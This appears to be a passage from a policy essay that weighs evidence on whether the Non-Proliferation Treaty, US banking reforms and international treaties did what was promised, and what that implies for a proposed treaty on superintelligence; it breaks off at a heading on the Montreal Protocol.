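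Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty often quote a warning from 1963, when there were four nuclear powers. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, imagined a future president facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Today there are nine. But Kennedy was answering a question about a ban on nuclear tests, and feared 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 "unless we are successful" in the test ban talks. A partial ban followed that August. The forecast was also one politician's guess, offered in support of a treaty he wanted, so the difference between it and today's count doesn't measure the effect of any agreement.

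The countries that built a bomb after Kennedy's warning are a better place to start.

| Country | First bomb or test | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1964 | Built it before the treaty existed, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | 1967 | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | About 1980 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs |
| Pakistan | 1998 (first test) | Never joined |
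| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

No country has managed to build a nuclear weapon while inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applied to it. The treaty may have stopped its members from building one. Or the countries that wanted a bomb may have stayed out, in which case membership mostly reflects what countries already intended. Political scientists call this screening, and it can make a useless treaty look effective because cautious governments are the ones that sign it.

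*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, weighs whether the treaty restrained its members or they simply had no interest in nuclear weapons, and concludes that it probably did restrain some. Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq all joined and then secretly worked towards a weapon, so clearly some members were interested. Inspectors helped to expose the Iranian and North Korean programmes, which let other governments respond with sanctions or threats.

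Inspectors have also missed secret nuclear work. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that may have been less than a year from a test. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked that the sites countries declared weren't making weapons. It now also tries to check that countries have no hidden sites. Even so, it largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

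#### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Statisticians have tried, with mixed success, to tell whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restrains its members or mainly attracts countries that were unlikely to build nuclear weapons anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 earlier studies, six associated membership with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful attempt is a 2016 paper by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and other variables, to avoid comparing countries as different as Switzerland and Pakistan.

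In the matched sample, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14% chance, which is about 83% lower. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that members were less likely to get a weapon.

The main objection is that some confounding remains, because leaders have good reason to hide a wish for a bomb and researchers can't match countries on intentions they can't observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that only a strong hidden factor would reverse the direction of their result. Their test supports the claim that the treaty helped at least somewhat, but it gives less support to the 83% figure, because a weaker hidden factor could still account for much of the gap.

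The data are also limited. So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's conclusion, and historians often don't know when a secret programme started or stopped. CSIS concludes that the paper is the most credible statistical answer available, but that nobody may ever be able to identify the treaty's true effect.

Even a perfect comparison of NPT members with non-members wouldn't show what the world would look like without the treaty. If the NPT also discouraged non-members, by making nuclear weapons less acceptable or nuclear exports harder to buy, the comparison would understate its effect. Kaplow (2015) adds that screening can be useful in itself, because countries' choices about whether to join several related agreements give others information about their intentions.

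Other policies deserve some of the credit. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* argues that some of them may have slowed proliferation more than the treaty did. For example, the superpowers pressed their allies not to build bombs, and in some cases protected them so that they felt less need for one. Reviewers in a second H-Diplo roundtable largely accepted the political scientist Nicholas Miller's case that American sanctions worked. The success of sanctions is hard to see, because a leader who expects them may never start a programme. An essay on the history site Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier", since many countries kept developing their nuclear abilities without building a weapon.

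Without the NPT there would probably be more than nine nuclear powers today, but nobody knows how many more. The treaty is best described as one essential part of a package that includes inspections and sanctions, since sanctions depend on someone detecting cheating, and inspections achieve little if nobody responds to what they find. The package may be weakening. In May 2026, the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

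### Which weaknesses would an AI treaty share?

The published work on these agreements contains little about AI. CSIS suggests that understanding why the NPT works could inform treaties on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons, but does not develop the comparison. Some parallels with AI are still fairly clear.

**Missing verification** did the most damage to the Biological Weapons Convention. The largest AI data centres are much easier to find than an anthrax plant, but small clusters of chips and research on algorithms, like work in biology, need little space and have many legitimate uses. Inspectors under an AI treaty would also find it far easier to check the chips a country has declared than to show that it has no others, a problem the IAEA met in Iraq with nuclear inspections. MIRI's draft treaty tries to do both. Good inspections can also protect the innocent. In the early 2000s, UN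 inspectors in Iraq found no evidence of the active weapons programmes that the Bush administration claimed existed, but the United States invaded anyway. Under a treaty that permits airstrikes on suspected AI projects, a mistaken accusation could do just as much harm.

The Agreed Framework was too narrow. Inspectors froze one route to a bomb while North Korea explored another, uranium enrichment. For AI, the second route is better algorithms, and MIRI's draft agreement would close it by restricting research. The Korean case suggests that a written ban isn't enough, because North Korea had promised not to enrich uranium and nobody could check.

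Both the Kellogg-Briand Pact and the Agreed Framework failed for political reasons. In 1931 the other signatories could see what Japan was doing and chose not to stop it. In 2002 the United States detected a violation, and within months neither side was keeping the deal. Better inspections would not have solved either problem, and might have ended the Agreed Framework sooner by revealing the uranium programme. They could also hasten the end of an AI treaty if any violation were grounds for abandoning the whole agreement.

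The biggest difference is how much each kind of treaty can fail before a catastrophe happens. Several more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1963, and none has used them in war. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one successful violator could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five countries could build superintelligence, and a treaty reduces each one's yearly chance of starting a secret project as much as the NPT appears to reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons, from 6.65% to 1.14%. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one country starts a project within 20 years falls from almost 100% to 68%. (A country that starts a project may not finish it, and nobody knows whether the nuclear figures apply to AI.) A reduction that would be a great success for nuclear policy might therefore leave most of the danger of superintelligence in place.

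Governments' reasons for cheating could also be different with superintelligence. A nuclear weapon doesn't usually threaten the government that builds it, and North Korea's leaders probably feel safer with theirs. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, would have much less reason to break a treaty than North Korea did. They might have more reason if they believed they could control it.

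## What happened when financial reforms were said to end crises?

Of the four reforms below, only federal deposit insurance came close to ending the danger it targeted, and it encouraged a different kind of risk. Banking crises followed the other three: the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, the Basel II capital rules of 2004 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Some of these were not full tests, because Basel II had barely taken effect when the 2008 crisis began, and Congress had loosened parts of Dodd-Frank before the bank runs of 2023.

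### The Federal Reserve Act of 1913

A bank with $100 of deposits might keep $10 in cash and lend out the rest for months or years. If depositors ask for $30 in one week, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, and it can fail even if its borrowers can repay. When depositors at other banks hear of the failure, they rush to withdraw their money too. The United States had panics like this in 1873, 1893 and 1907.

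Part of the problem was that the supply of cash didn't grow when people wanted more of it. In 1900 Congress let banks issue more notes, but Senator Robert Owen, who sponsored the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, complained in *The Federal Reserve Act* (1919) that the currency "remained inelastic altho expanded". The 1913 act created twelve regional Reserve Banks, which could issue new money and lend it to member banks against sound short-term loans. A solvent bank could then pay its depositors without having to sell assets quickly at low prices.

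Owen said it was the country's duty to provide a means by which periodic panics "shall be stopped", words that Carlson and Wheelock quote at the start of their history, *The Lender of Last Resort*. He was stating a purpose more than making a forecast. The famous forecast, that panics would be "mathematically impossible", is usually attributed to the 1914 report of the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks. But *The Federal Reserve System and World War I*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, takes the phrase from a 1952 history by Studenski and Krooss, so Owen's own words are better evidence of what the act's supporters promised.

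The system worked at first. According to Gorton and Metrick (2013), in *The Federal Reserve and Financial Regulation*, it prevented a panic in the early 1920s. But between 1930 and 1933 about 9,000 banks suspended business, more than a third of those in the country. There were several reasons:

- About two thirds of American banks had never joined the Federal Reserve System and couldn't borrow from it directly. Most of the banks that failed were in this group.
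- Members could borrow only against certain kinds of asset, and many had run out of them.
- After the early 1920s, the Fed deliberately discouraged borrowing. Gorton and Metrick say it created a "stigma" around the loans, which contributed to the later panics.
- In October 1931, in the middle of the crisis, the Fed raised interest rates to protect the dollar's link to gold.

Some of the banks were also insolvent because farm and property prices had collapsed, and an emergency loan can't rescue a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts.

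The border between two Federal Reserve districts runs through Mississippi, which makes the state's experience in the Depression something close to an experiment. When a large financial firm in Tennessee collapsed in late 1930, panic spread across the region. The Atlanta Fed, which covered southern Mississippi, lent freely to troubled banks, and the St Louis Fed, which covered the north, did not. The economists Gary Richardson and William Troost compared the two halves in 2009. Between July 1930 and July 1931, the number of banks fell by about 10% in the south, from 135 to 121, and by 20% in the north, from 165 to 132. If the north had lost banks at the southern rate, about 16 more would have survived. A paper from the Manhattan Institute cites this episode as evidence that the Federal Reserve had the tools to respond to a crisis but lacked effective leadership.

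It is harder to say what would have happened without the act. In 1907, banks jointly limited cash withdrawals until the panic passed. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that banks would probably have done so again in 1930 if they hadn't been relying on the Fed, and that this would have ended the panic sooner. If so, the act replaced an older defence with one that officials didn't use.

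According to *The Federal Reserve System and World War I*, the "conceited notion" that panics were impossible probably contributed to the Fed's lack of attention to preventing crises in the following decades. An exaggerated claim about a policy can therefore make the policy less effective, because the people in charge stop preparing for it to fail.

### Federal deposit insurance

The Banking Act of 1933 took a different approach to panics by creating the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which promised to repay depositors if their bank failed, up to a limit that began at $2,500. The insurance works mostly by preventing failures, because depositors who are sure of being repaid have no reason to run, so a rumour can no longer destroy a sound bank.

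President Roosevelt was reluctant to guarantee bank deposits. He said in March 1933 that a guarantee would protect bad banks along with good ones and encourage unsound banking. Events bore out the supporters' hopes and, later, Roosevelt's fear.

| Period | Approximate bank failures per year |
|---|---|
| 1921–29 | 630 |
| 1930–33 | 2,300 |
| 1934–42 | 45 |
| 1943–74 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1980–94 | 108 |
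| 2008–12 | 93 |

The figures before 1934 count all commercial banks that suspended business, including some that later reopened, while the later figures count insured banks that failed or needed help from the FDIC. This difference is far too small to explain a fall from 2,300 a year to 45.

Deposit insurance was only one of the things that helped. Roosevelt had closed every bank in March 1933 and let only those that officials considered sound reopen, and depositors started bringing their cash back months before the insurance began. Thousands of weak banks had already closed for good. The government also invested in the surviving banks, and prices began to rise again after the dollar left the gold standard.

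Deposit insurance was neither necessary nor always sufficient to prevent bank failures. Canada introduced it only in 1967, yet none of its banks failed during the Depression, probably because it had a few large banks with branches across the country. Eight American states had set up their own insurance schemes before 1930, and all eight collapsed, because a fund that covers only one state's banks can run out of money when a local crop fails.

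A comparison from 1985 suggests that the federal guarantee in particular helped prevent runs. Depositors in Ohio and Maryland ran on savings institutions that relied on private insurance funds. Similar institutions with federal insurance kept their depositors, even though many were in terrible condition.

#### The savings and loan crisis

Those institutions, called savings and loans, took short-term deposits and made fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to 30 years. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. By the early 1980s, a large part of the industry was insolvent if its assets were valued at market prices.

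Insured depositors had no reason to care whether their institution was sound. Without insurance, they would probably have forced the worst institutions to close. In 1980 Congress also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000, and new laws let savings and loans move into riskier business such as commercial property. Supervisors allowed many insolvent savings and loans to stay open.

A simple example shows why their owners might gamble. Suppose an institution owes insured depositors $100 million but has assets worth only $95 million.

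| | Safe investment | Risky investment |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of assets | $95m | 50% chance of $120m, 50% chance of $60m |
| Average value | $95m | $90m |
| Owners' average gain | $0 | $10m |
| Insurer's average loss | $5m | $20m |

The risky investment is worse overall, but the owners prefer it because they keep the profit if it succeeds and the insurer pays if it fails. When people take more risk because someone else would bear the losses, economists call it moral hazard.

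Cleaning up the savings and loan crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Rising interest rates caused the original losses, but deposit insurance allowed insolvent institutions to attract new deposits and lose more money. This is good evidence that insurance combined with lax supervision creates moral hazard. Closing insolvent institutions promptly would have prevented much of the damage.

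Even so, nobody lost federally insured deposits, and there was no nationwide panic like those of the early 1930s. Deposit insurance did most of what its supporters had wanted, but it couldn't make banks themselves safe.

### The Basel II capital rules

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who take losses first. A bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital can lose up to $8 and still repay its lenders. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, agreed on minimum levels of capital, with crude adjustments for how risky each type of asset was. Basel II, published in 2004, tied capital more closely to measured risk.

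The committee said it wanted to strengthen the soundness and stability of international banking. The 2008 crisis contradicts that claim, but the claim was weaker than the one made for the Fed in 1914, because the committee didn't promise to end crises.

Under Basel II, regulators multiplied the value of each asset by a "risk weight" and required capital of at least 8% of the result. For some assets, large banks could use their own models or internal ratings, which often gave lower weights. The minimum for $100 of each asset below is $8 times its risk weight.

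| Asset worth $100 | Risk weight | Minimum capital | Maximum borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to an unrated company | 100% | $8.00 | $92.00 |
| Ordinary home mortgage | 35% | $2.80 | $97.20 |
| Top-rated mortgage security | 20% | $1.60 | $98.40 |
| Safest such security, under the internal ratings approach | 7% | $0.56 | $99.44 |

With $8 of capital, a bank could make $100 of company loans or buy $500 of top-rated mortgage securities. A bank that bought the securities would report the same capital ratio as one that made the loans, but a 1.6% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

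This makes sense if the risk weights are right, because safer assets need less protection. But errors in the weights are dangerous, and the rule gives banks a reason to buy the assets whose risks regulators have most underestimated. In 2007 and 2008, many top-rated mortgage securities lost much more than 1.6% of their value. Rating agencies had assumed that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole United States at once. When prices did, securities that had looked independent lost value together.

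In June 2007, Britain's financial regulator allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to use the Basel II models. Northern Rock expected to need less capital as a result and announced a higher dividend in July. In September, its depositors queued to withdraw their money. They had good reason to, since Britain's deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full. The bank's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow from financial markets. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers, which followed rules based on Basel II, reported risk-weighted capital of nearly 11% in May 2008 and failed that September.

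But Basel II didn't cause most of the losses of 2008. European banks were still moving to the new rules, and ordinary American banks had not adopted them. American rules had, though, given top-rated mortgage securities the same 20% weight since 2002. The crisis therefore tested the use of ratings and models to measure safety, which the older and newer rules shared, but it only partly tested Basel II.

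Earlier adoption probably wouldn't have helped much. When 26 American institutions calculated in 2004 and 2005 what the new rules would require of them, their total minimum capital came out about 15% lower. That alarmed American regulators, who delayed adoption. After the crisis, the Basel Committee added a minimum "leverage ratio" of 3%, which ignores risk weights. It requires $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, however safe they look.

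### Dodd-Frank and the end of bailouts

During the 2008 crisis, the American government used public money to support banks and the insurer AIG because it feared that their collapse would bring down the economy. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Remarks on Signing the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, Obama (2010) promised that "there will be no more tax-funded bailouts, period." The better-known wording, "taxpayer-funded", appears in a press release from Congressman Barney Frank (2010), one of the act's two namesakes.

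In that passage, Obama promised that the public would never again pay for Wall Street's mistakes and that no firm would be protected because it was too big to fail. A government could keep the first promise and break the second by rescuing a firm with money from other banks. Obama also cautioned that regulators would have to stay vigilant and that "no law can force anybody to be responsible", which people who repeat the slogan usually leave out.

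The act gave the FDIC power to take over a large failing financial firm and wind it down. Shareholders and lenders would bear the losses, and if the firm's assets didn't cover the costs, other large financial companies would pay. The largest firms also had to write "living wills", which are plans for their own failure. According to Federal Reserve History's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010*, Obama's account of the 2008 crisis summarises what legislators believed caused it, whether or not scholars agree.

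#### Silicon Valley Bank

The promise was tested in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had about $209 billion in assets and had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which carry little risk of default but lose value when interest rates rise. The same weakness had ruined savings and loans 40 years earlier.

More than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On 9 March, after the bank announced a loss on its bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

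Under the normal rules, customers with uninsured deposits would have had to wait for their money and might have lost some of it. On 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used an emergency exception to guarantee every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Fed began lending to other banks against the full face value of their bonds, even if the bonds had fallen in price, and the Treasury set aside $25 billion to cover any losses on those loans.

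Several groups bore the cost:

- The two banks' shareholders and some of their lenders got no protection, and senior managers lost their jobs.
- The FDIC's insurance fund, which is financed by fees on banks, covered the failed banks' losses.
- In November 2023 the FDIC put the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.3 billion and decided to recover it through a special charge, mostly on large banks.

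Taxpayers therefore didn't pay for the depositors directly, so the first promise held in a narrow sense. But banks can pass the charge on to customers or shareholders, and the public carried some of the risk through the Treasury's backstop. The government came less close to keeping the second promise. It rescued large depositors, including the technology company Circle, which had $3.3 billion at the bank, because it feared what would happen if they took losses. Most people would call that a bailout of the depositors, though not of the bank's owners.

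Officials relied on an exception that Congress had created in 1991, rather than on Dodd-Frank's new power to wind down large firms. In 2018, Congress had exempted banks of this size from some of the act's stricter rules, which might otherwise have made the bank less likely to fail. But those rules focused heavily on the dangers of 2008, and nobody knows whether they would have forced the bank to deal with its interest-rate risk in time.

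Without the guarantee, runs might have spread to other regional banks, or worried depositors might have calmed down over the following week. The officials had one weekend to decide. A rescue had limited costs, while a panic could have had enormous ones, so they understandably chose the rescue. A legislature that promises never to approve such a rescue is making that promise for future officials who will face the same choice.

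### What the Financial Stability Board found

Two years earlier, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had examined whether the post-2008 reforms were working. Its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) covered reforms in many countries, namely higher capital requirements, closer supervision and powers to wind down failing banks, so it does not assess Dodd-Frank alone.

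Large banks rarely fail, so the evaluators examined the steps through which the reforms should work rather than counting crises. In one test, they compared large "systemically important" banks, which faced the toughest rules, with other banks before and after 2012. Both groups began with capital of around 12% of risk-weighted assets. By 2018, the large banks had reached about 16%, well above the others. But the differences between the groups' trends were mostly not statistically significant, partly because other reforms had made all banks raise more capital.

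The evaluators also tested whether investors still expected rescues. Investors who expect the government to save a bank will lend to it at a lower interest rate, so unusually cheap borrowing can suggest that they expect a bailout. The evaluators estimated this advantage by comparing large banks' bond, share and default-insurance prices with those of other firms or with a model's predictions. The advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the 2008 crisis. That is disappointing, although investors badly underestimated banks' risks before 2008, and large banks can also borrow cheaply for other reasons.

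Governments had also continued to rescue some banks with public money, even in countries with well-developed rules. Since 2016, regulators had used the new powers to wind down or sell three large domestic banks, but they had not yet used them on any bank of global importance.

The evaluation also estimated that the reforms have a benefit worth 0.30% of GDP and a cost of 0.09%. For the member countries of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which had a combined GDP of about $72 trillion, that is a benefit of $216 billion and a cost of $65 billion. The benefit comes from rarer and milder crises, and the cost from more expensive loans, which reduce investment. The FSB considers this estimate conservative because the model counts some benefits as costs and leaves others out. But the model also assumes that more capital makes crises less likely, so its result can't be used as evidence for that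 claim.

The FSB represents many of the authorities that designed the reforms, so there is reason to treat its favourable conclusion with some care. But it also published unwelcome findings, and six outside academics reviewed its methods. In *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, the economist Martin Hellwig is more critical of the 2020 draft. He acknowledges progress but sees important gaps in how authorities would fund a bank while winding it down, cooperate across borders and handle the politics of imposing losses.

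The crisis at Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, tested some of these reforms in March 2023. Swiss authorities had a plan to wind the bank down, but they once again preferred a rescue to an untested procedure. They arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with large public guarantees that ended that August without a loss to taxpayers.

### Risk that moves, and risk that grows

Most often in these cases, a reform reduces one danger and people respond in ways that create another.

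**Risk moves to places the rule doesn't cover.** By 2008, investors kept trillions of dollars in money-market funds, which looked like bank accounts but had no deposit insurance. After Lehman failed, a fund that held its debt announced that its $1 shares were worth 97 cents. Investors pulled about $300 billion out of similar funds within a week, and the Treasury had to guarantee the funds. This was like a bank run, but in a part of the financial system that deposit insurance didn't cover. Similarly, Chinese companies rented abroad the chips they couldn't import. The post-2008 reforms also pushed some lending from banks to other firms. The Financial Stability Board found that this might make the system more stable, by dividing lending among more types of lender, but that some of these firms had helped spread financial stress in March 2020.

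**People take more risks when they feel protected.** Insured depositors stopped checking whether savings and loan associations were sound, and banks borrowed more against assets that regulators had labelled safe. If a reform halves the danger of each risky loan but banks then make 50% more of them, the total danger falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was, a drop of a quarter instead of a half. If banks made more than twice as many risky loans as before, the total danger would rise.

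Either response could weaken an AI policy. If governments licensed every model that passed a safety test, companies might train models to do well on that test, just as banks accumulated assets with low risk weights. Customers might also trust a licensed model with more sensitive work. Anyone estimating the benefit of licensing should subtract these effects, but should base their size on evidence rather than assume that they cancel the whole benefit.

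The pattern doesn't fit every case, because some failures don't require a new way around the rules. The Fed failed in the 1930s mostly because it couldn't lend to some banks and didn't use some of its tools. Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from an old, well-understood risk that managers and supervisors had neglected.

Deposit insurance is the best evidence that a reform can produce a lasting improvement even when people adapt to it. The crises of the 1980s and 2008 were expensive, but people with insured deposits largely stopped joining bank runs, and the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank came overwhelmingly from customers whose deposits were above the insurance limit. Insurance also had an advantage over the Fed's lending powers because depositors knew in advance that they would be repaid, whereas a struggling bank in 1930 could not be sure that its regional Reserve Bank would help.

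Legislators also had many chances to repair their mistakes. The failures of the 1930s led to deposit insurance, the savings and loan crisis led to rules for closing weak banks earlier, and the 2008 crisis led to the leverage ratio. Each repair came after a disaster that the country survived. A policy against AI catastrophe could improve in the same way if smaller accidents revealed its weaknesses first. But if MIRI is right that people would get no second try with a superintelligent system, the first version would have to be much better than any of these reforms.

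## How often does a single policy do what was promised?

Single policies usually achieve less than their supporters promise. Researchers who pooled studies of international treaties found that treaties outside trade and finance mostly had no measurable benefit. Social programmes often show small effects or none when evaluated. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a large exception.

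### Starting from a rate

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the present one that their success rate helps estimate its chance of success. In the same way, insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers.

A legislator can start from the success rate of past treaties and adjust it for how the new one differs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of comparable treaties achieved their aim, so the odds of success are 1 to 4. The new treaty has strong penalties, which were three times as common among the treaties that worked as among those that failed. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

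The starting rate has to come from a complete list of cases or a fair sample. The Kellogg-Briand Pact and the Dodd-Frank Act aren't a fair sample, because people remember them partly for the size of the promise or the disappointment. Suppose that 70 out of 100 treaties work, but historians write about only 15 of the 100, 12 of which failed. Someone who reads only the histories would put the success rate at 20%. An advocate who collects success stories would put it too high. Individual cases are still useful for learning how policies fail.

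### What happened when researchers counted treaties

The legal scholar Steven Hoffman led the largest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. He writes in Democracy Without Borders that during the ten-year project, his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects numerically. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. The team published its findings in 2022.

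The treaties fall into three groups, based on figures in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Subject | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable intended effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable intended effect in any of the four |

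*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement is the only treaty design choice linked to better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from the treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

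That finding about enforcement rests on very little evidence. Outside trade and finance, only two treaties had penalties, and both were environmental. Only some of the 28 treaties in the last group were about security, and none of those had penalties, so the data can't show whether penalties make a security treaty work. The oversight result also comes mostly from treaties on other subjects, which makes it less discouraging for an AI treaty that depends on inspectors.

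Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the attention and social pressure of negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation. Treaties with fewer parties tended to do better, perhaps because drafters weaken the terms when they have more parties to satisfy.

#### How the team pooled the results

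One study might measure child labour and another tariffs, so the team needed a common scale. It converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cuts child labour by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.25, and another cuts it by 10 points, with a standard error of 5. Their Z-statistics are 4 and 2, so the treaty with the smaller effect has the higher Z-statistic. A pooled Z-statistic is therefore better evidence of whether treaties have an effect than of how large that effect is.

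Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, originally planned to divide each effect by the variation in the outcome among countries, which would have kept information about the effect's size. They also said they would be "liberal" about combining different populations, treaties and outcomes, and would examine the differences afterwards. A reader interested in AI can reasonably object that an average across treaties on torture, fishing and tariffs doesn't describe any particular treaty.

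Confounding is a more serious problem. Repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, which makes the treaties look harmful. A treaty can also look effective because the countries that join would have complied anyway, as may be true of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this selection bias is a real problem, but point out that a treaty can both attract cooperative countries and restrain them, so evidence that it attracts them doesn't show that it has no effect.

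The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has the most harmful record of any treaty in the meta-analysis, including more child labour and no improvement in health. But *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites earlier work that found weak evidence of higher measles vaccination after ratification, and notes that results for human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. The convention's effects are hard to measure because almost every country joined within a few years, leaving researchers few non-members for comparison.

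"No measurable effect" can also mean that nobody has measured well enough. Poirier and Hoffman say this about many of the treaties, and they want better studies. The review is good evidence against assuming that a treaty works because governments signed it, but it doesn't give the percentage of treaties that succeed.

#### The tobacco treaty

The same team's study of a single treaty shows more clearly what a careful test involves. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, binds 181 countries. Cigarette consumption per adult fell afterwards, but it had been falling since about 1985. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) therefore asked whether consumption fell faster than it would have without the treaty.

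The study used data from 71 countries to estimate, in two ways, what tobacco consumption would have been without the treaty. One method extended the trend from before 2003. The other predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics and tobacco industry, based on how those factors had related to consumption before the treaty. Neither method showed that global consumption fell faster with the treaty than it would have without it.

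The second method's results did differ by income and region. After 2003, adults in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income and Asian countries smoked over 500 more. This may be because tobacco companies moved their efforts to places with weaker rules, but the study can't establish that.

Taxes, smoking bans and advertising bans reduce smoking when a country fully implements them. The treaty recommends these measures, but it didn't detectably speed up the global decline in smoking. An AI treaty could have the same problem even if every measure in it would work when fully implemented.

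### Domestic programmes and the iron law

The sociologist Peter Rossi proposed as an "iron law" of evaluation that the expected measured effect of a large social programme is zero. A companion "stainless steel law" is that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. The laws became popular with sceptics of government, but *Program Evaluation’s Path to Greater Policy Relevance* describes them as an informal and humorous overstatement.

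Rossi came to regret how people used the laws. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered* (2003), Rossi admits that they rested on a strong impression from reading evaluations, not an empirical study, and says they "cannot be taken seriously as originally stated". By then many good evaluations had found substantial effects. Rossi still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect, but had no firm count.

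Rossi also thought that most evaluations were too poorly done to trust. Large research firms ran good ones, but small organisations with little money ran many more evaluations, often because a funder required them. A small, badly designed evaluation may miss a real benefit, so a null result from one is weak evidence that the programme failed. The iron law is therefore a useful warning against optimism, but it can't serve as a base rate.

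### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. Nudges are much more modest than treaties, but researchers have a complete set of trials for them, which they lack for treaties. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. They compared these with trials published in academic journals.

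| Trials | Average increase in take-up | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

Nudges worked in government, but their average effect was about a sixth of the average reported in journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 percentage points, to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves.

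Small trials make selective publication worse because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance. If a trial has a standard error of 4 points, its result must be at least about 8 points to be significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, only trials that overestimate it by more than 6 points will qualify, and if journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see those trials. Anyone who estimates the benefit of an AI policy from published successes may overestimate it for the same reason.

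### How well experts predict policy effects

Experts tend to expect too much of interventions. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the government results, and most overestimated them. People who worked on nudges professionally were almost perfectly calibrated, perhaps because they had seen many ordinary trials, including disappointing ones. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) also reports that behavioural scientists systematically overestimate how well interventions work.

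The broadest recent evidence comes from *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which analyses all 100 projects posted on a forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and results were known for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

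Experts may have a larger advantage over the general public. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the households did far worse (*Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*).

If these patterns hold for AI policy, forecasters' rankings of policies deserve more trust than their estimates of how much risk each policy removes. Nobody has tested this. AI forecasters are also at a disadvantage compared with nudge practitioners, who get results within months, because nobody has seen the result of a treaty against superintelligence.

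### The Montreal Protocol

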